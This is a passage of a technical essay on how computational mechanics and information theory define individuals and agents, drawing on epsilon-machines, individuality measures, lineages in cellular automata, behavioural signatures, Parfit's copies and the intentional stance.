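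The learner also meets the path criterion, since from $(h,n)$ it moves only to $(h,n+1)$ or $(h+1,n+1)$. If someone erases its counts, it jumps to $(0,0)$. No transition leads there, so the path breaks. But if the learner has a reset button and we count pressing it as an observation, the same jump is an ordinary transition. The vacuum cleaner's software update raises the same difficulty, since it breaks the path unless we count it as one of the cleaner's inputs.

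To calculate how much information the learner passes on, we need probabilities for its observations, so we treat them as tosses of a coin whose probability of landing 1 was picked uniformly between 0 and 1. The first state passes on no information, because only one state is possible at the start. The state after 11 observations carries 3.58 bits, and the state before it accounts for 2.81 of them, or 78 per cent. After about 1,000 observations, the share is 93 per cent. By this criterion, the learner only gradually becomes something that persists.

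### When the probabilities are mixed or change

A coin with a randomly picked bias is a stationary process but not an ergodic one. Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, analyse a family of such processes, in which some mechanism picks parameters at random and keeps them for the whole record. For any one coin, past tosses say nothing about future ones. But an observer who doesn't know the bias can use the past to estimate it, and so to predict. The mutual information between $M$ past symbols and $N$ future ones grows roughly as

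$$\frac{K}{2}\log\frac{MN}{M+N},$$

where $K$ is the number of parameters picked. For a coin, $K$ is 1, so doubling both lengths adds about half a bit, without limit.

A single coin can have several machines, depending on what we assume. If we treat its bias as known, it has one causal state. If we treat it as one of many coins with different biases and assume an infinite past, the history determines the bias, so there is one causal state for each possible bias. Every toss leads back to the same state, so no path connects the states for different biases. The path criterion therefore gives the sensible result that one coin never turns into another.

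If we start watching at the first toss instead, the causal states are the pairs $(h,n)$, because the learner's formula is also the exact probability of the next toss. The process now changes state at every step, although the coin never changes, because each toss adds information about the coin. So a change of causal state needn't be a change in the thing itself. We also can't tell from a single record whether the coin was picked from many or was the only one.

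This growth in information is not a sure sign of a learning process. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby distinguish processes in which the information between past and future stays finite, grows logarithmically or grows as a power law. They associate power-law growth with learning models that have infinitely many parameters. Crutchfield and Marzen reply, in effect, that such growth reflects the structure of particular processes rather than a general principle of learning. Logarithmic growth also occurs in some ergodic processes at the onset of chaos, even though nothing has picked a hidden parameter.

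The same-machine criterion is too easy to meet for non-stationary processes. If the cleaner's habits change overnight, no machine with fixed probabilities describes both days, but a machine whose probabilities depend on the date can. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* defines machines in a way that allows this. Such a machine can accommodate any change, so a vacuum cleaner until Tuesday and a lawnmower from Wednesday would count as the same agent.

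We can also expand the process to include the cause of the change. If we record the manufacturer's updates too, the old and new habits can become two groups of states in a larger machine, and an update moves the machine from one group to the other. The cleaner has then entered a new state rather than become a new agent. So whether the machine or only its state has changed depends on how much of the world the process includes.

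### Machines inferred from one another

In *Structural Drift* (Crutchfield and Whalen, 2010), the machine itself changes. The researchers use an epsilon-machine $M_0$ to generate $N$ symbols, then infer a new machine, $M_1$, from those symbols alone. They use $M_1$ to generate another $N$ symbols, infer $M_2$ from them, and so on. They compare the procedure to the children's game of Telephone. Each machine usually differs a little from the one before because each sample is finite.

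One run started from a fair coin with $N=100$. The coin's bias drifted, and after 115 generations the machine produced only tails. It could not change after that, because a sample of nothing but tails leads back to the same machine. Crutchfield and Whalen call this condition structural stasis, which a machine reaches when its entropy rate falls to zero. A standard formula from genetics, which treats each generation's genes as a random sample of the last generation's, gives an average time to stasis of about 139 generations for this case.

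They also ran the procedure 30 times from the golden mean process, with $N=1{,}000$. For a while the machine kept its two states, and only the probability of a 0 from state A drifted. There were two ways for this to end:

- The probability could fall close to zero, so that the inference procedure merged the two states. The machine became a one-state coin that nearly always produced a 1, and usually went on to produce nothing else.
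- The probability could rise to 1, so that the process alternated strictly between 0 and 1.

An alternating series and a constant series of 1s are both perfectly predictable endpoints, but the first requires one bit of memory and the second requires none. The golden mean machine often lost a state, while a coin very rarely gained one. With a modified procedure that could also add states, some machines grew to eight or more states, and some runs ended in repeating cycles of three to six symbols.

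These results suggest a looser version of the same-machine criterion, in which the probabilities may drift as long as the states and transitions stay the same. The golden mean machine would then persist for many generations and end when its states merged. But when it ended would depend on how different two states must be for the inference procedure to keep them separate.

Crutchfield and Whalen call each machine's source its teacher, so by their description the run from the fair coin contains 116 learners. A single agent that repeatedly retrained itself on its own output could produce the same series of machines, so the series can't be used to determine whether there is one agent or 116. The path criterion doesn't help, because no transition leads from one machine's states to another's. Information passes from each machine to the next, but eventually the starting point can't be inferred.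 A machine that produces only 1s could have descended from a coin, the golden mean process or the even process.

### What predicts the system's next state

Krakauer and colleagues want a way to detect individuals, including colonies and cultural systems, that doesn't rely on membranes or reproduction. They divide a set of measurements into a system $S$ and its environment $E$ and ask what predicts the system's next state. They define three quantities:

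- $A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n)$ is organismal individuality, the information that the system's present state gives about its next one.
- $A = I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n)$ is colonial individuality, the information that the system's state adds once we know the environment's.
- $nC = I(S_{n+1};E_n \mid S_n)$ is environmental determination. When it is zero, the system is informationally closed.

The present states of the system and the environment together give information about the system's next state, and this total can be split in two ways. Writing it as $A^* + nC$ credits the system with everything its own state can predict and the environment with only the remainder. Writing it as $A + I(S_{n+1};E_n)$ does the reverse.

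Their example has two units, the system and its environment, which each take the value +1 or −1. The system's next value can depend on its own present value, the environment's value, and the product of the two, and the researchers vary the strength of each influence. They try a random environment and one with memory, which keeps its value 98.2 per cent of the time. In some extreme cases, the quantities are easy to work out by hand:

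| The system's next value | Environment | $A^*$ (bits) | $A$ (bits) | $nC$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value, kept 98.2% of the time | random | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| The environment's value | random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The environment's value | keeps its value 98.2% of the time | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The product of the two values | random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A system that keeps its own value has the same $A^*$ as one that copies a slowly changing environment. A weathercock in a steady wind would have a high $A^*$, though the wind sets its direction at every moment. Its $A$ is zero, which shows that the persistence comes from the environment. The system that multiplies the two values behaves like a light switch that someone presses at random. Its present position does not help predict the next one, so $A^*$ is zero. But anyone who also records the presses can predict the next position exactly,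 so $A$ is one bit.

How much information a system passes on depends heavily on the time step. The system that keeps its value 98.2 per cent of the time passes on 0.87 bits over one step, but only about 0.0005 bits over a hundred. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that the regularities may disappear over very short or very long periods. Identity is also transitive, unlike high mutual information: if the cleaner is the same on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday and Wednesday, it is the same on Monday and Wednesday. Something that never changes has an $A^*$ of zero, because there is no uncertainty about its state for the past to reduce.

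Growth causes a more serious problem. The 2014 version proposes adding variables to the system until they no longer improve its prediction of its own future, and says that adding a second organism's limbs would be unlikely to help. But $A^*$ never falls when variables are added. If two independent cleaners in different flats each have an $A^*$ of 0.87 bits, the pair has 1.74 bits. The procedure would therefore count them as one individual, then add everything else with a memory. Krakauer and colleagues concede in 2020 that $A^*$ and $A$ can't locate an exact boundary without some penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the framework to groups of species in a model, describes an individual as a subsystem whose self-prediction gets worse with any addition, a condition the raw value of $A^*$ can't meet.

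Replacing parts causes no problem if the variables are quantities such as a chemical's concentration, but it is harder to handle if each variable belongs to a particular part. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* describes the framework as dividing a given set of variables into a system and an environment, so the system is always a fixed list of variables. The measures do not connect one list with a different list later, with the two lists needed when a cell divides, or with the combined list needed when systems merge.

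The framework is based on information theory rather than causal states. It compares the values of variables one step apart and does not group histories by what they predict. The 2014 version proves that if $nC$ is zero, the system's earlier states do not help predict its next state once its present state is known. The present state is then a sufficient summary of the system's own past, like a causal state, though it may not be the smallest such summary. Agents that respond to their surroundings are rarely closed in this sense, as the example of the cleaner and the undetected chair showed.

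### Entities as patterns in space and time

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) avoids fixed lists by starting from spatiotemporal patterns. A pattern is a set of particular values at particular places and times. It counts as an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable, a property that Biehl calls complete local integration. Taken literally, this means that however we divide the pattern into two parts $a$ and $b$,

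$$P(a,b) > P(a)\,P(b).$$

The logarithm of the ratio of the two sides measures, in bits, how strongly the parts support each other.

In a row of cells, for example, each cell copies its left-hand neighbour's last value at every step, with a one-in-ten chance of error. At the start, each cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. One possible pattern is a 1 in cell 1 at time 0, in cell 2 at time 1 and in cell 3 at time 2. Its probability is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.405$. If the first value were independent of the other two, the probability would be $0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.225$, which is smaller by a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits. Treating the last value as independent also gives 0.85 bits, and treating the middle one as independent gives 0.98 bits. Each value makes the other two more likely, so the pattern is an entity even though it occupies a new cell at every step.

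If cell 1 holds a 1 at all three times, those three values do not form an entity. They came from three different cells and are independent, so the ratio is exactly 1. The condition follows the moving 1 rather than the cell, much as local causal states follow a particle.

If a copying error makes the moving value 1, 1 and then 0, the final 0 is only a fifth as probable given the other two values as it would be if it were independent of them. The longer pattern that includes the 0 therefore isn't an entity, and the original entity ends just before the error. An entity can still change completely, as long as the rest of the pattern makes each change more likely. The vacuum cleaner might therefore remain the same entity if every part is replaced on a regular schedule, but a rare fault might end that entity even if the machine survives it.

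When an entity splits, the condition allows several entities and does not single out one as the continuation of the original. If two cells each copy the same earlier cell, again with one error in ten, and all three hold a 1, the three values together are an entity. The earlier value and either copy are also an entity, which would make two overlapping entities with a shared beginning. The two copies without their source also count as an entity, with a ratio of 1.64, although neither affects the other.

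Unrelated cells can merge into one entity because of what happens later. Suppose a cell copies one of two unrelated neighbours, chosen at random. If all three values are 1, they form an entity, and the smallest of the ratios is 4/3. The two neighbours form no entity by themselves. A pattern can also grow by taking in new cells, as long as every part still makes the rest more likely.

All this depends only on the probabilities of patterns, not on causal states. An entity that moves from one set of variables to another also has no predefined list of actions, and Biehl defines actions for entities. Without some such definition, there would be no outputs from which to build an epsilon-transducer.

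### Lineages that divide and join

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) develops a path criterion that treats splitting and merging as ordinary events. The path runs through regions of a cellular automaton rather than through the states of an epsilon-machine. The size of each step is the length in bits of the longer of two programs: the shortest one that computes the region's new contents from its old ones, and the shortest one that computes the old from the new. Both programs are given the automaton's rule and the times, which don't count toward their length. A path whose steps are all at most $k$ bits can gradually lead to a completely different region. Such paths can also be joined end to end without increasing $k$, so the relation is transitive in the forward direction, unlike high mutual information.

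But continuity alone isn't enough. If the original object is simple, a short program can regenerate its contents from nothing, so chains that need only short programs can link it to almost any region, including empty space. Doubrovinski therefore adds a test by intervention. When someone replaces the contents of an earlier region, a short program must, for most replacements, be able to recover the new contents from the later region. A sequence of regions that passes both tests is a lineage, and an individual at a given time is a group of lineages between which such changes can still pass.

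An individual can split under the parity rule, in which a cell on a square grid becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and otherwise 0. Any pattern in a square $q$ cells wide turns into four fronts that move outwards in different directions, one cell per step. Influence also travels at one cell per step, so from step $q$ onwards a change to one front can never reach another. This causal separation makes the fronts four distinct individuals, whether or not they are copies of the original. They are exact copies when the number of steps is a power of two and at least $q$.

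The definition gives a similar answer to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, in which someone replaces a ship's planks one by one and builds a second ship from the old ones. A change made to the ship before the work starts will show up in both later ships, but once the work is done, a change to either ship stays in that ship. The original has therefore divided in two, and there is no further fact about which ship is the original. Two lineages merge when changes to each begin to reach the other. Two colliding particles could count as merging if the particle they produce preserves changes made to both.

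Growth is allowed if each step adds only a few bits. But to trace what became of a region, Doubrovinski keeps only descendants close to the smallest size that preserves the region's changes, which leaves out most of what has been added.

The paper calls for some caution because it is a single-author preprint, and Doubrovinski states that an AI system formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. The argument that the four fronts separate is short enough to check by hand, but the ship example is an informal illustration. The framework uses program lengths and interventions instead of causal states, and it requires a system that one can alter at will and rerun.

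An engineer could run a limited version of the intervention test on the vacuum cleaner by changing both its program and its stored map of the flat before the software update, then checking which changes survived. If the update preserved the map but overwrote the program, the map's lineage would continue and the old program's would end.

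## Telling one particular person from another

If two neighbours own the same model of vacuum cleaner with the same software, an epsilon-transducer fitted to either machine would show what kind of machine it is, but not whose it is. Similarly, a doctor may recognise from a recording that a sleeper has a certain illness without knowing who the sleeper is.

The basic definitions of computational mechanics describe kinds rather than individuals. Shalizi and Crutchfield define a pattern as something that helps to predict sequences drawn from an ensemble, which is all the sequences a process could produce, with their probabilities. They contrast this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that reproduces one particular sequence. By the uniqueness theorem, two devices with the same statistics share one epsilon-machine, and watching them for longer wouldn't help tell them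 apart. *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* (2026) states that no amount of data can distinguish two models that generate the same distribution of observations.

### Behaviour as a signature

If no two people behave exactly alike, a sufficiently detailed machine would fit only one of them. To see how much behaviour we would have to record, we can start with the simplest case and model each person's answers to invitations as tosses of a biased or fair coin. Ann says yes to half of her invitations and Ben to six in ten, with every answer independent of the others. We have a record of answers from one of them, and at first we consider Ann and Ben equally likely to be the source.

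Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of Ann by 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. Each no multiplies them by 0.5/0.4, or 5/4. If the record is Ann's, the two answers are equally common, so the average evidence per answer is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{5}{4} \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}.$$

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Odds of a million to one correspond to 19.9 bits, so reaching them takes about 680 answers on average. The number needed varies a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of about 260 answers.

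*On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (Darwin and Kiefer, 2022) extends this calculation to models with hidden states. When the tolerated error is small, the expected number of observations is still roughly the logarithm of that error divided by the average evidence per observation. This average is hard to calculate in general, but the paper gives an efficient method for unifilar models, which include finite-state epsilon-machines.

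We can calculate the average evidence per symbol by hand for the golden mean process. Suppose Ann's machine is the usual one, and Ben's differs only in emitting a 1 from state A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. State B always emits a 1 in both machines, so it provides no evidence. Ann's machine is in state A two thirds of the time, so the average is 0.0196 bits per symbol, and reaching odds of a million to one takes about 1,000 symbols.

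Some pairs are much easier to separate. A single 00 rules out the golden mean process. Others may never be separable, for example if two people behave differently only at the start. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) shows that a computer can check efficiently whether a long enough record would tell two hidden Markov models apart with as small a chance of error as one likes. If it would, the chance of error falls exponentially with the length of the record.

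Darwin and Kiefer also try their test on two models of sleep, which other researchers had fitted to brain recordings from 51 healthy and 51 ill people. In simulated records, the evidence grew by about 0.0115 bits per 30-second interval. At that rate, reaching odds of a million to one takes about 1,700 intervals, or 14 hours of sleep. But this only separates ill sleepers from healthy ones and doesn't identify individuals within either group.

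Picking out one person is harder because some other people may be very similar to them. The evidence per observation shrinks with the square of the difference, so telling a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.501 takes about 6.9 million answers. But people differ in many ways at once, and evidence from independent habits adds up. If Ann and Ben had a hundred independent habits that each differed as much as their answers to invitations, about seven observations of each habit would be enough to tell them apart.

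A statistical model of a person's behaviour can serve as a signature that identifies them. *Privacy of Dependent Users Against Statistical Matching* (2018) models users as Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the present one. All the chains have the same structure but different transition probabilities. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an adversary can identify the user behind an anonymised record by counting its transitions. *No NAT'd User left Behind* (2014) uses hidden Markov models to learn and recognise one target user's network traffic. Neither paper uses causal states, but an epsilon-machine could serve the same purpose.

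### When the person changes too

Identifying a person by a signature means comparing a new record with an old one, so it can go wrong if the person has changed in between. Suppose Ann becomes more sociable. Once her probability of saying yes rises above 0.55, her answers count, on average, as evidence for Ben. If it reaches 0.6, the test will wrongly favour Ben by a million to one after about 690 answers, and a longer record will tend to raise those odds further.

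We could keep Ann's signature up to date, but we would have to know which of the new answers were hers, which is what we needed the signature for. Or we could use a larger machine that describes how Ann changes. But if Ann and Ben are both learners of the kind described earlier, which keep count of what they have observed, that machine would be the same for both. They differ only in their counts, and Ben would reach Ann's state if he observed the same numbers of 0s and 1s. Ann's signature would then identify only a state that any learner of the same kind could be in.

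### Twitter users as epsilon-machines

The nearest empirical work is on Twitter users. In *Predictability of User Behavior in Social Media*, Darmon, Sylvester and colleagues (2013) took the 3,000 most active of 12,043 users and recorded, for each ten-minute window of the day, a 1 if the user tweeted and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a causal-state model to 45 days of each user's record and used it to predict the next four days, one window at a time.

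The baseline always predicted whichever symbol had been more common in the 45-day training period. The causal-state models improved on it mainly for people who tweeted in more than a fifth of the windows. For the others, predicting "no tweet" every time was hard to improve on. The causal-state models did about as well as echo state networks, which are neural networks whose internal connections are random and fixed. The causal-state models did worst by comparison for users whose last four days differed most from the training period.

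Darmon, Rand and Girvan (2019), in *Computational landscape of user behavior on social media*, repeated the exercise with 15,000 users, 28 weeks of training data, 16 weeks of test data and a tougher baseline that predicted activity from the time of day and day of the week. Epsilon-machines beat this baseline for 72 per cent of users. Epsilon-transducers, which also used the times when other people mentioned the user, beat it for 82.1 per cent.

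Most of the machines were very simple:

| Type of epsilon-machine | Users in 2013 | Users in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| One state (a coin) | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| Two states | 58.8% | 37.7% |

The typical user with a two-state machine alternates between active and passive periods. In the 2019 data, 5,408 people had a two-state machine, so the machine's structure can be used to identify what kind of user produced a record, but thousands of people could still be that user.

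The transition probabilities would narrow this down, though perhaps slowly. If two coin-like users post in 5 and 6 per cent of windows, each window provides about 0.00135 bits of evidence, so reaching odds of a million to one takes some 14,700 windows. At 13 hours a day, as in the 2019 study, that is 27 weeks, long enough for someone's habits to change.

These studies predict users' behaviour, which is a different task from identifying users. A user who rarely posts is easy to predict, but the same forecast fits thousands of other people. Ann's answers are as unpredictable as a fair coin, yet 680 of them are usually enough to tell her from Ben. To test identification, researchers would fit a machine to each user in one period, then check whether a record from a later period is more probable under that user's own machine than under anyone else's. Neither study did this, though the 2013 paper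 suggests comparing models from separate periods to check whether behaviour is stable. No one appears to have published a test of causal-state models as a criterion of personal identity.

Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that the people in the sample behaved differently enough to be told apart, and it wouldn't help distinguish the two vacuum cleaners.

### Adding place and past

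To distinguish exact copies, we could add each one's location and history to the description. Location separates two copies at any given moment, since they can't both be in the same place. The difficulty is matching the copies at one moment with the copies at a later one.

Suppose two devices, one in a left-hand window and one in a right-hand window, independently produce the golden mean process. An observer who records both windows needs four causal states, AA, AB, BA and BB, with a statistical complexity of 1.837 bits. Another observer records only the total number of 1s at each step. AB and BA give the same predictions for these totals, so they merge, leaving three states and a statistical complexity of 1.392 bits.

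The difference is 4/9 of a bit. The devices are in different states 4/9 of the time, and it then takes one bit to specify which device is in which state. The second observer's causal states omit this bit because it doesn't affect any future total.

Someone who knows how the devices work can still follow them for a while. If one device is in A and the other in B at two successive steps, they must have exchanged states, because a device in B always moves to A. But eventually, after two steps on average, both are in A. When they next differ, the totals don't show which device was which before.

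The first observer avoids this problem because the record includes the window each symbol came from. But a window identifies a device only as long as the device stays there. If someone swaps the two devices overnight while they are in the same state, the probabilities for each window stay the same. To detect the swap, we would need something like a camera that followed each device along an unbroken path. We can use location to tell the devices apart only because we have tracked them, and tracking already relies on the continuity that the description was supposed to explain.

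The same is true of the past. Suppose one of the two vacuum cleaners scratched a table in May. We can tell which one did it only if we have followed the cleaners since then or have a record that stayed with the right machine. The cleaner's own memory is no help if someone has since copied it to the other machine. A serial number works only if nobody moves the label, and a number stored in the software gets copied with everything else.

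It is still sensible to identify an individual by following it along a continuous path. Doubrovinski's lineages are one precise version of this approach, and they use interventions to check that the later thing depends on the earlier one. But the path then identifies the individual, and the causal states only describe its behavior along that path.

### Parfit's copies

Copies of people are central to the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Moore and Gottlieb summarise in *Never forget where you came from*. In his Branch Line case, a machine scans a person and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while the original stays alive. The copy isn't the original, since there are now two people. Parfit argues that the original still has as much reason to care about the copy's future as about their own.

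Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a range of possible operations, each replacing more of a person with parts and memories of someone else. Parfit thinks that somewhere in the middle of the range, whether the result is still the same person becomes an empty question. He concludes that personal identity isn't what matters. If anything justifies special concern for our own future, he thinks it is Relation R, his name for psychological connections, such as memory, and chains of them. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, Relation R comes in degrees.

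Information theory can express some of this. Suppose a person's psychology consists of 100 independent bits, and surgeons replace $k$ of them with someone else's. The result carries $100-k$ bits of information about the first person. As $k$ increases, this amount falls steadily from 100 to 0, with no jump that could mark where that person ends. A defender of all-or-nothing identity could set a threshold, but the bit count gives no basis for choosing one.

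In the Branch Line case, the two people are in the same state just after the copying and carry the same information about the earlier person. Their states diverge as they have different experiences, but the copying itself gives neither a better claim to be the earlier person. The probabilities are the same whether one holds that the person continues only in the original body or that branching ends the person altogether.

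The framework can at least separate similarity from dependence. Suppose someone far away is, by chance, in exactly the same state as Ann. The two would respond alike to everything, so they are as similar as Ann and a scanned copy. But if Ann had learned something else the day before the scan, the copy would have known it too, while the chance duplicate would not. This difference matters for psychological-continuity views that require the connections to have the right kind of cause, as Parfit's definition of Relation R does. We can test for dependence by intervening, but the result doesn't settle which kinds of cause are the right ones or whether identity survives branching.

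Moore and Gottlieb consider a reply from biology. Personal identity may be a biological reality that persists through realistic events, even if it fails in science fiction. Perhaps no machine could exactly replicate a living body, and anything that preserved a person's psychology would also preserve some physical continuity. If so, tracking the body would be enough to identify a human being in practice. But tracking the body wouldn't help the repair shop if someone had copied one vacuum cleaner's program and stored map to the other. The shop could still return the right body to each flat, but the owners might disagree about whether they wanted the body back or the program and map.

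## What separates an agent from any other process with states

A twelve-hour clock that shows hours and minutes steps through 720 readings in a fixed order. Each reading implies a different future, so the clock has 720 causal states and a statistical complexity of about 9.5 bits. Unlike the clock, the reset-and-hold controller responds to what it observes, but it has only three causal states and a statistical complexity of 1.52 bits. The weather has causal states too, so a process can have them, even many of them, without being an agent.

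Dividing a process into inputs and outputs isn't enough to identify an agent. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any joint process of two variables can arise from two transducers in feedback. For example, we could call temperature an observation and rainfall an action, and describe the sky as having a policy. They also offer a way to judge when such a split is useful. Suppose the two transducers have $|R|$ and $|S|$ hidden states, and the second has $|X|$ possible actions. An observer needs $|R||S||X|-1$ numbers to track them as one block, but only $|R|+|S||X|-2$ to track them separately.

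When we split the golden mean process into two transducers without memory, $|R|$ and $|S|$ are both 1 and $|X|$ is 2, so both formulas give 1 and the split saves nothing. Two unrelated hidden Markov models, each with three hidden states and two symbols, need 7 numbers instead of 17. A saving is therefore evidence of separable parts, but it doesn't show that the parts are agents, because two volcanoes on different continents could produce it as easily as two robots.

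### Observers that carry a model

An agent might differ from a clock because it carries a model of its surroundings. Crutchfield and Alexandra Jurgens develop this idea in *Agentic Information Theory*. Their "cognitive agent" observes a process and uses each observation to update the state of an internal model. The model is normally the epsilon-machine of the environment, and they assume the agent has already synchronised with it.

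They measure two things about each observation. Its surprise is $-\log_2 P(x)$, where $P(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the symbol $x$ just before it appeared. Its degree of meaning is

$$\Theta(x) = -\log_2 P(\sigma),$$

where $\sigma$ is the state that the model moves to after $x$, and $P(\sigma)$ is the long-run probability of that state. The meaning itself is the state $\sigma$. For an agent that observes the golden mean process and has the right model, the values are:

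| State before | Observation | Surprise (bits) | State after | Degree of meaning (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | A | 0.585 |
| A | 0 | 1 | B | 1.585 |
| B | 1 | 0 | A | 0.585 |
| B | 0 | infinite | reset | 0 |

In state A, a 0 and a 1 are equally surprising, but the 0 has more meaning because it leads to the rarer state. In state B, a 1 is no surprise, yet it has the same degree of meaning as any other 1. The observation in the last row never occurs in this process. If it did, the model would have no interpretation for the second 0, so the agent would return to a start state of complete ignorance. Crutchfield and Jurgens would call this observation meaningless.

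They prove that the average degree of meaning equals the statistical complexity. Here it is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.585 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.585$, or 0.918 bits. The proof takes one line, because the statistical complexity is by definition the average of $-\log_2 P(\sigma)$. Shalizi and colleagues used $-\log_2 P(\sigma)$ to make particles stand out in cellular automata. It measures how rare a state is, both there and here, and doesn't depend on whether an observation matters to the agent. A fair coin has only one causal state, so every toss has a degree of meaning of zero, even for someone who has bet heavily on it.

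The definitions also apply to an agent whose model is wrong. In one example, the agent uses the golden mean machine to interpret a series that strictly alternates between 0 and 1. After each 1, the agent expects a fair coin toss, so the 0 that always follows gives it one bit of surprise. After each 0, it correctly expects a 1. The agent therefore experiences half a bit of surprise per symbol from a series that is perfectly predictable. It also misjudges the meanings. With the correct machine, every symbol would have a degree of meaning of one bit, but this agent gives 0.585 bits to each 1 and 1.585 to each 0. (The differences are −0.415 and 0.585 bits. The published table has other values for an agent that has synchronised, but they don't follow from the paper's formula.)

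The alternating series never contradicts the agent's model, because it never contains 00, the one pair the model forbids. The series is also less surprising to the agent than its model predicts, at 0.5 bits per symbol instead of 0.667, so low surprise doesn't guarantee a correct model. In another example, the agent uses the golden mean machine to interpret the even process, in which one 0 can follow another. About one symbol in nine is then impossible according to the agent's model, but the agent can't learn from this because its model is fixed.

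Crutchfield and Jurgens state their main simplifications at the outset and plan to relax them in later papers. These include a fixed model, a stationary environment and an agent that takes no actions. Without actions, the definition covers anything that tracks a process with a predictive model. A weather station with a forecasting program would qualify, although it does not act on the weather and has no preferences about it.

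### Decisions under a given utility

People who use the forecasts do have such an interest. In Brodu (2011), *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, it takes the form of a utility function $U(y,z)$, which is the pay-off from acting on the prediction $y$ when $z$ is what happens. Brodu's example is a user who has to decide whether to put some equipment outdoors. The pay-off for having it outside is 1 if the day is sunny and −2 if it rains. Keeping it inside pays 0 if it rains and −1 if the day is sunny, because the user has missed an opportunity. If the probability of rain is $r$, the expected pay-offs are

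$$\text{outside: } (1-r) - 2r = 1 - 3r, \qquad \text{inside: } -(1-r) = r - 1.$$

Outside is better when $r$ is below 1/2.

Suppose that the weather has four causal states, two of which differ only in what they imply for the day after tomorrow:

| Causal state | Chance of rain tomorrow | Pay-off outside | Pay-off inside | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 | outside |
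| Calm before a storm | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.9 | outside |
| Changeable | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.7 | outside |
| Wet | 0.8 | −1.4 | −0.2 | inside |

Brodu defines a decisional state as a set of histories with the same best decisions and the same expected pay-off from them. "Settled" and "calm before a storm" merge into one decisional state, while "changeable" remains separate because its expected pay-off is lower, leaving three decisional states. Grouping histories only by their best decisions gives two states, which Brodu calls iso-prediction states. If the four causal states are equally common, the user needs 2 bits to store the causal state, 1.5 bits for the decisional state and 0.81 bits for the iso-prediction state.

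No utility function of this kind can divide a causal state. All histories in a causal state give the same probabilities for what happens next, so each decision has the same expected pay-off after any of them. The causal states are therefore detailed enough whatever the user wants. There are fewer decisional states, but they are harder to keep up to date. For example, someone who remembers only that it was a good day to leave the equipment outside can't tell whether a storm is due.

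The user has to supply the utility. If rain did 10 units of damage instead of 2, the threshold would fall from 1/2 to 1/6, and the equipment would stay inside in changeable weather, though the weather itself would be no different. Brodu describes the utility function as knowledge from outside the data. He also assumes that decisions don't affect the system, which is reasonable for equipment and weather but not for a vacuum cleaner, whose decisions change where the dirt is. Decisional states can therefore describe a process in relation to an agent's known goals, but they can't be used to identify something as an agent or find out what its goals are.

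### Behaviour as if it had a goal

To discover a system's goals, we would have to work backwards from its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) express a version of this idea mathematically. They ask when we can consistently describe a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more.

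They represent the system's behaviour by a transducer, called its policy, that receives sensor values and emits actions. They then imagine an environment, called a teleo-environment, that receives the actions and emits sensor values, along with a signal for success or no success that the system can't observe. The goal is for success to occur at least once. The policy is optimal for that teleo-environment if no other policy makes this more probable. We may then describe the system as if it believed it was in such an environment and was trying to succeed.

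The imagined environment can be very different from the real one. If a vacuum cleaner drives under the sofa, its policy might be optimal both for an environment with dirt there and for one with a charging dock there. McGregor and colleagues accept both descriptions and consider this freedom a strength, because an observer who takes the intentional stance can often do so in several ways.

Every system has at least one description of this kind, because all policies are equally good, and therefore optimal, in an environment where success never occurs. A stricter test would require the system's policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy passes this test in some teleo-environment, but that no random policy passes it in any.

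A random policy fails because it is a mixture of deterministic ones. If a cleaner turns left or right at random when it hits a wall, its policy can be optimal only if the deterministic policies in the mixture are optimal too. For a deterministic policy, we can construct an environment in which any departure that could happen lowers the chance of success. The sensor values are random, and success occurs with probability 1/2 at each step until the system first departs from the policy, after which it never occurs again. A system that follows the policy forever succeeds with probability 1, while one that departs from it at the third step has three chances of success and fails with probability 1/8.

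A clock passes this stricter test because it behaves as if it believed that showing the wrong time would end all hope of success. The cleaner that turns at random fails, although most people would sooner call the cleaner an agent than the clock. McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by special features of their behaviour. They doubt that it would often be useful to attribute such contrived beliefs to a real agent, but their framework cannot rank one attribution above another.

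The attributed beliefs also change in a surprising way. Suppose that a system's first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If it succeeds, a second success requires action A. If it fails, success requires action B. The system can't observe whether the first step succeeded. An outside observer would think that action A is probably the one that brings success, but the best choice is B, because a second success adds nothing. The system therefore acts as if it were certain that it had not yet succeeded.

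McGregor and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the policy that remains after some steps is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update accounts for the actions and sensor values and assumes that success has not occurred. They call this value-laden filtering. One can avoid it by choosing another attribution, in which success can occur only once, and updating that by the ordinary Bayes' rule. Either way, the beliefs that best fit an agent's behaviour may differ from the belief state an outside observer would compute.

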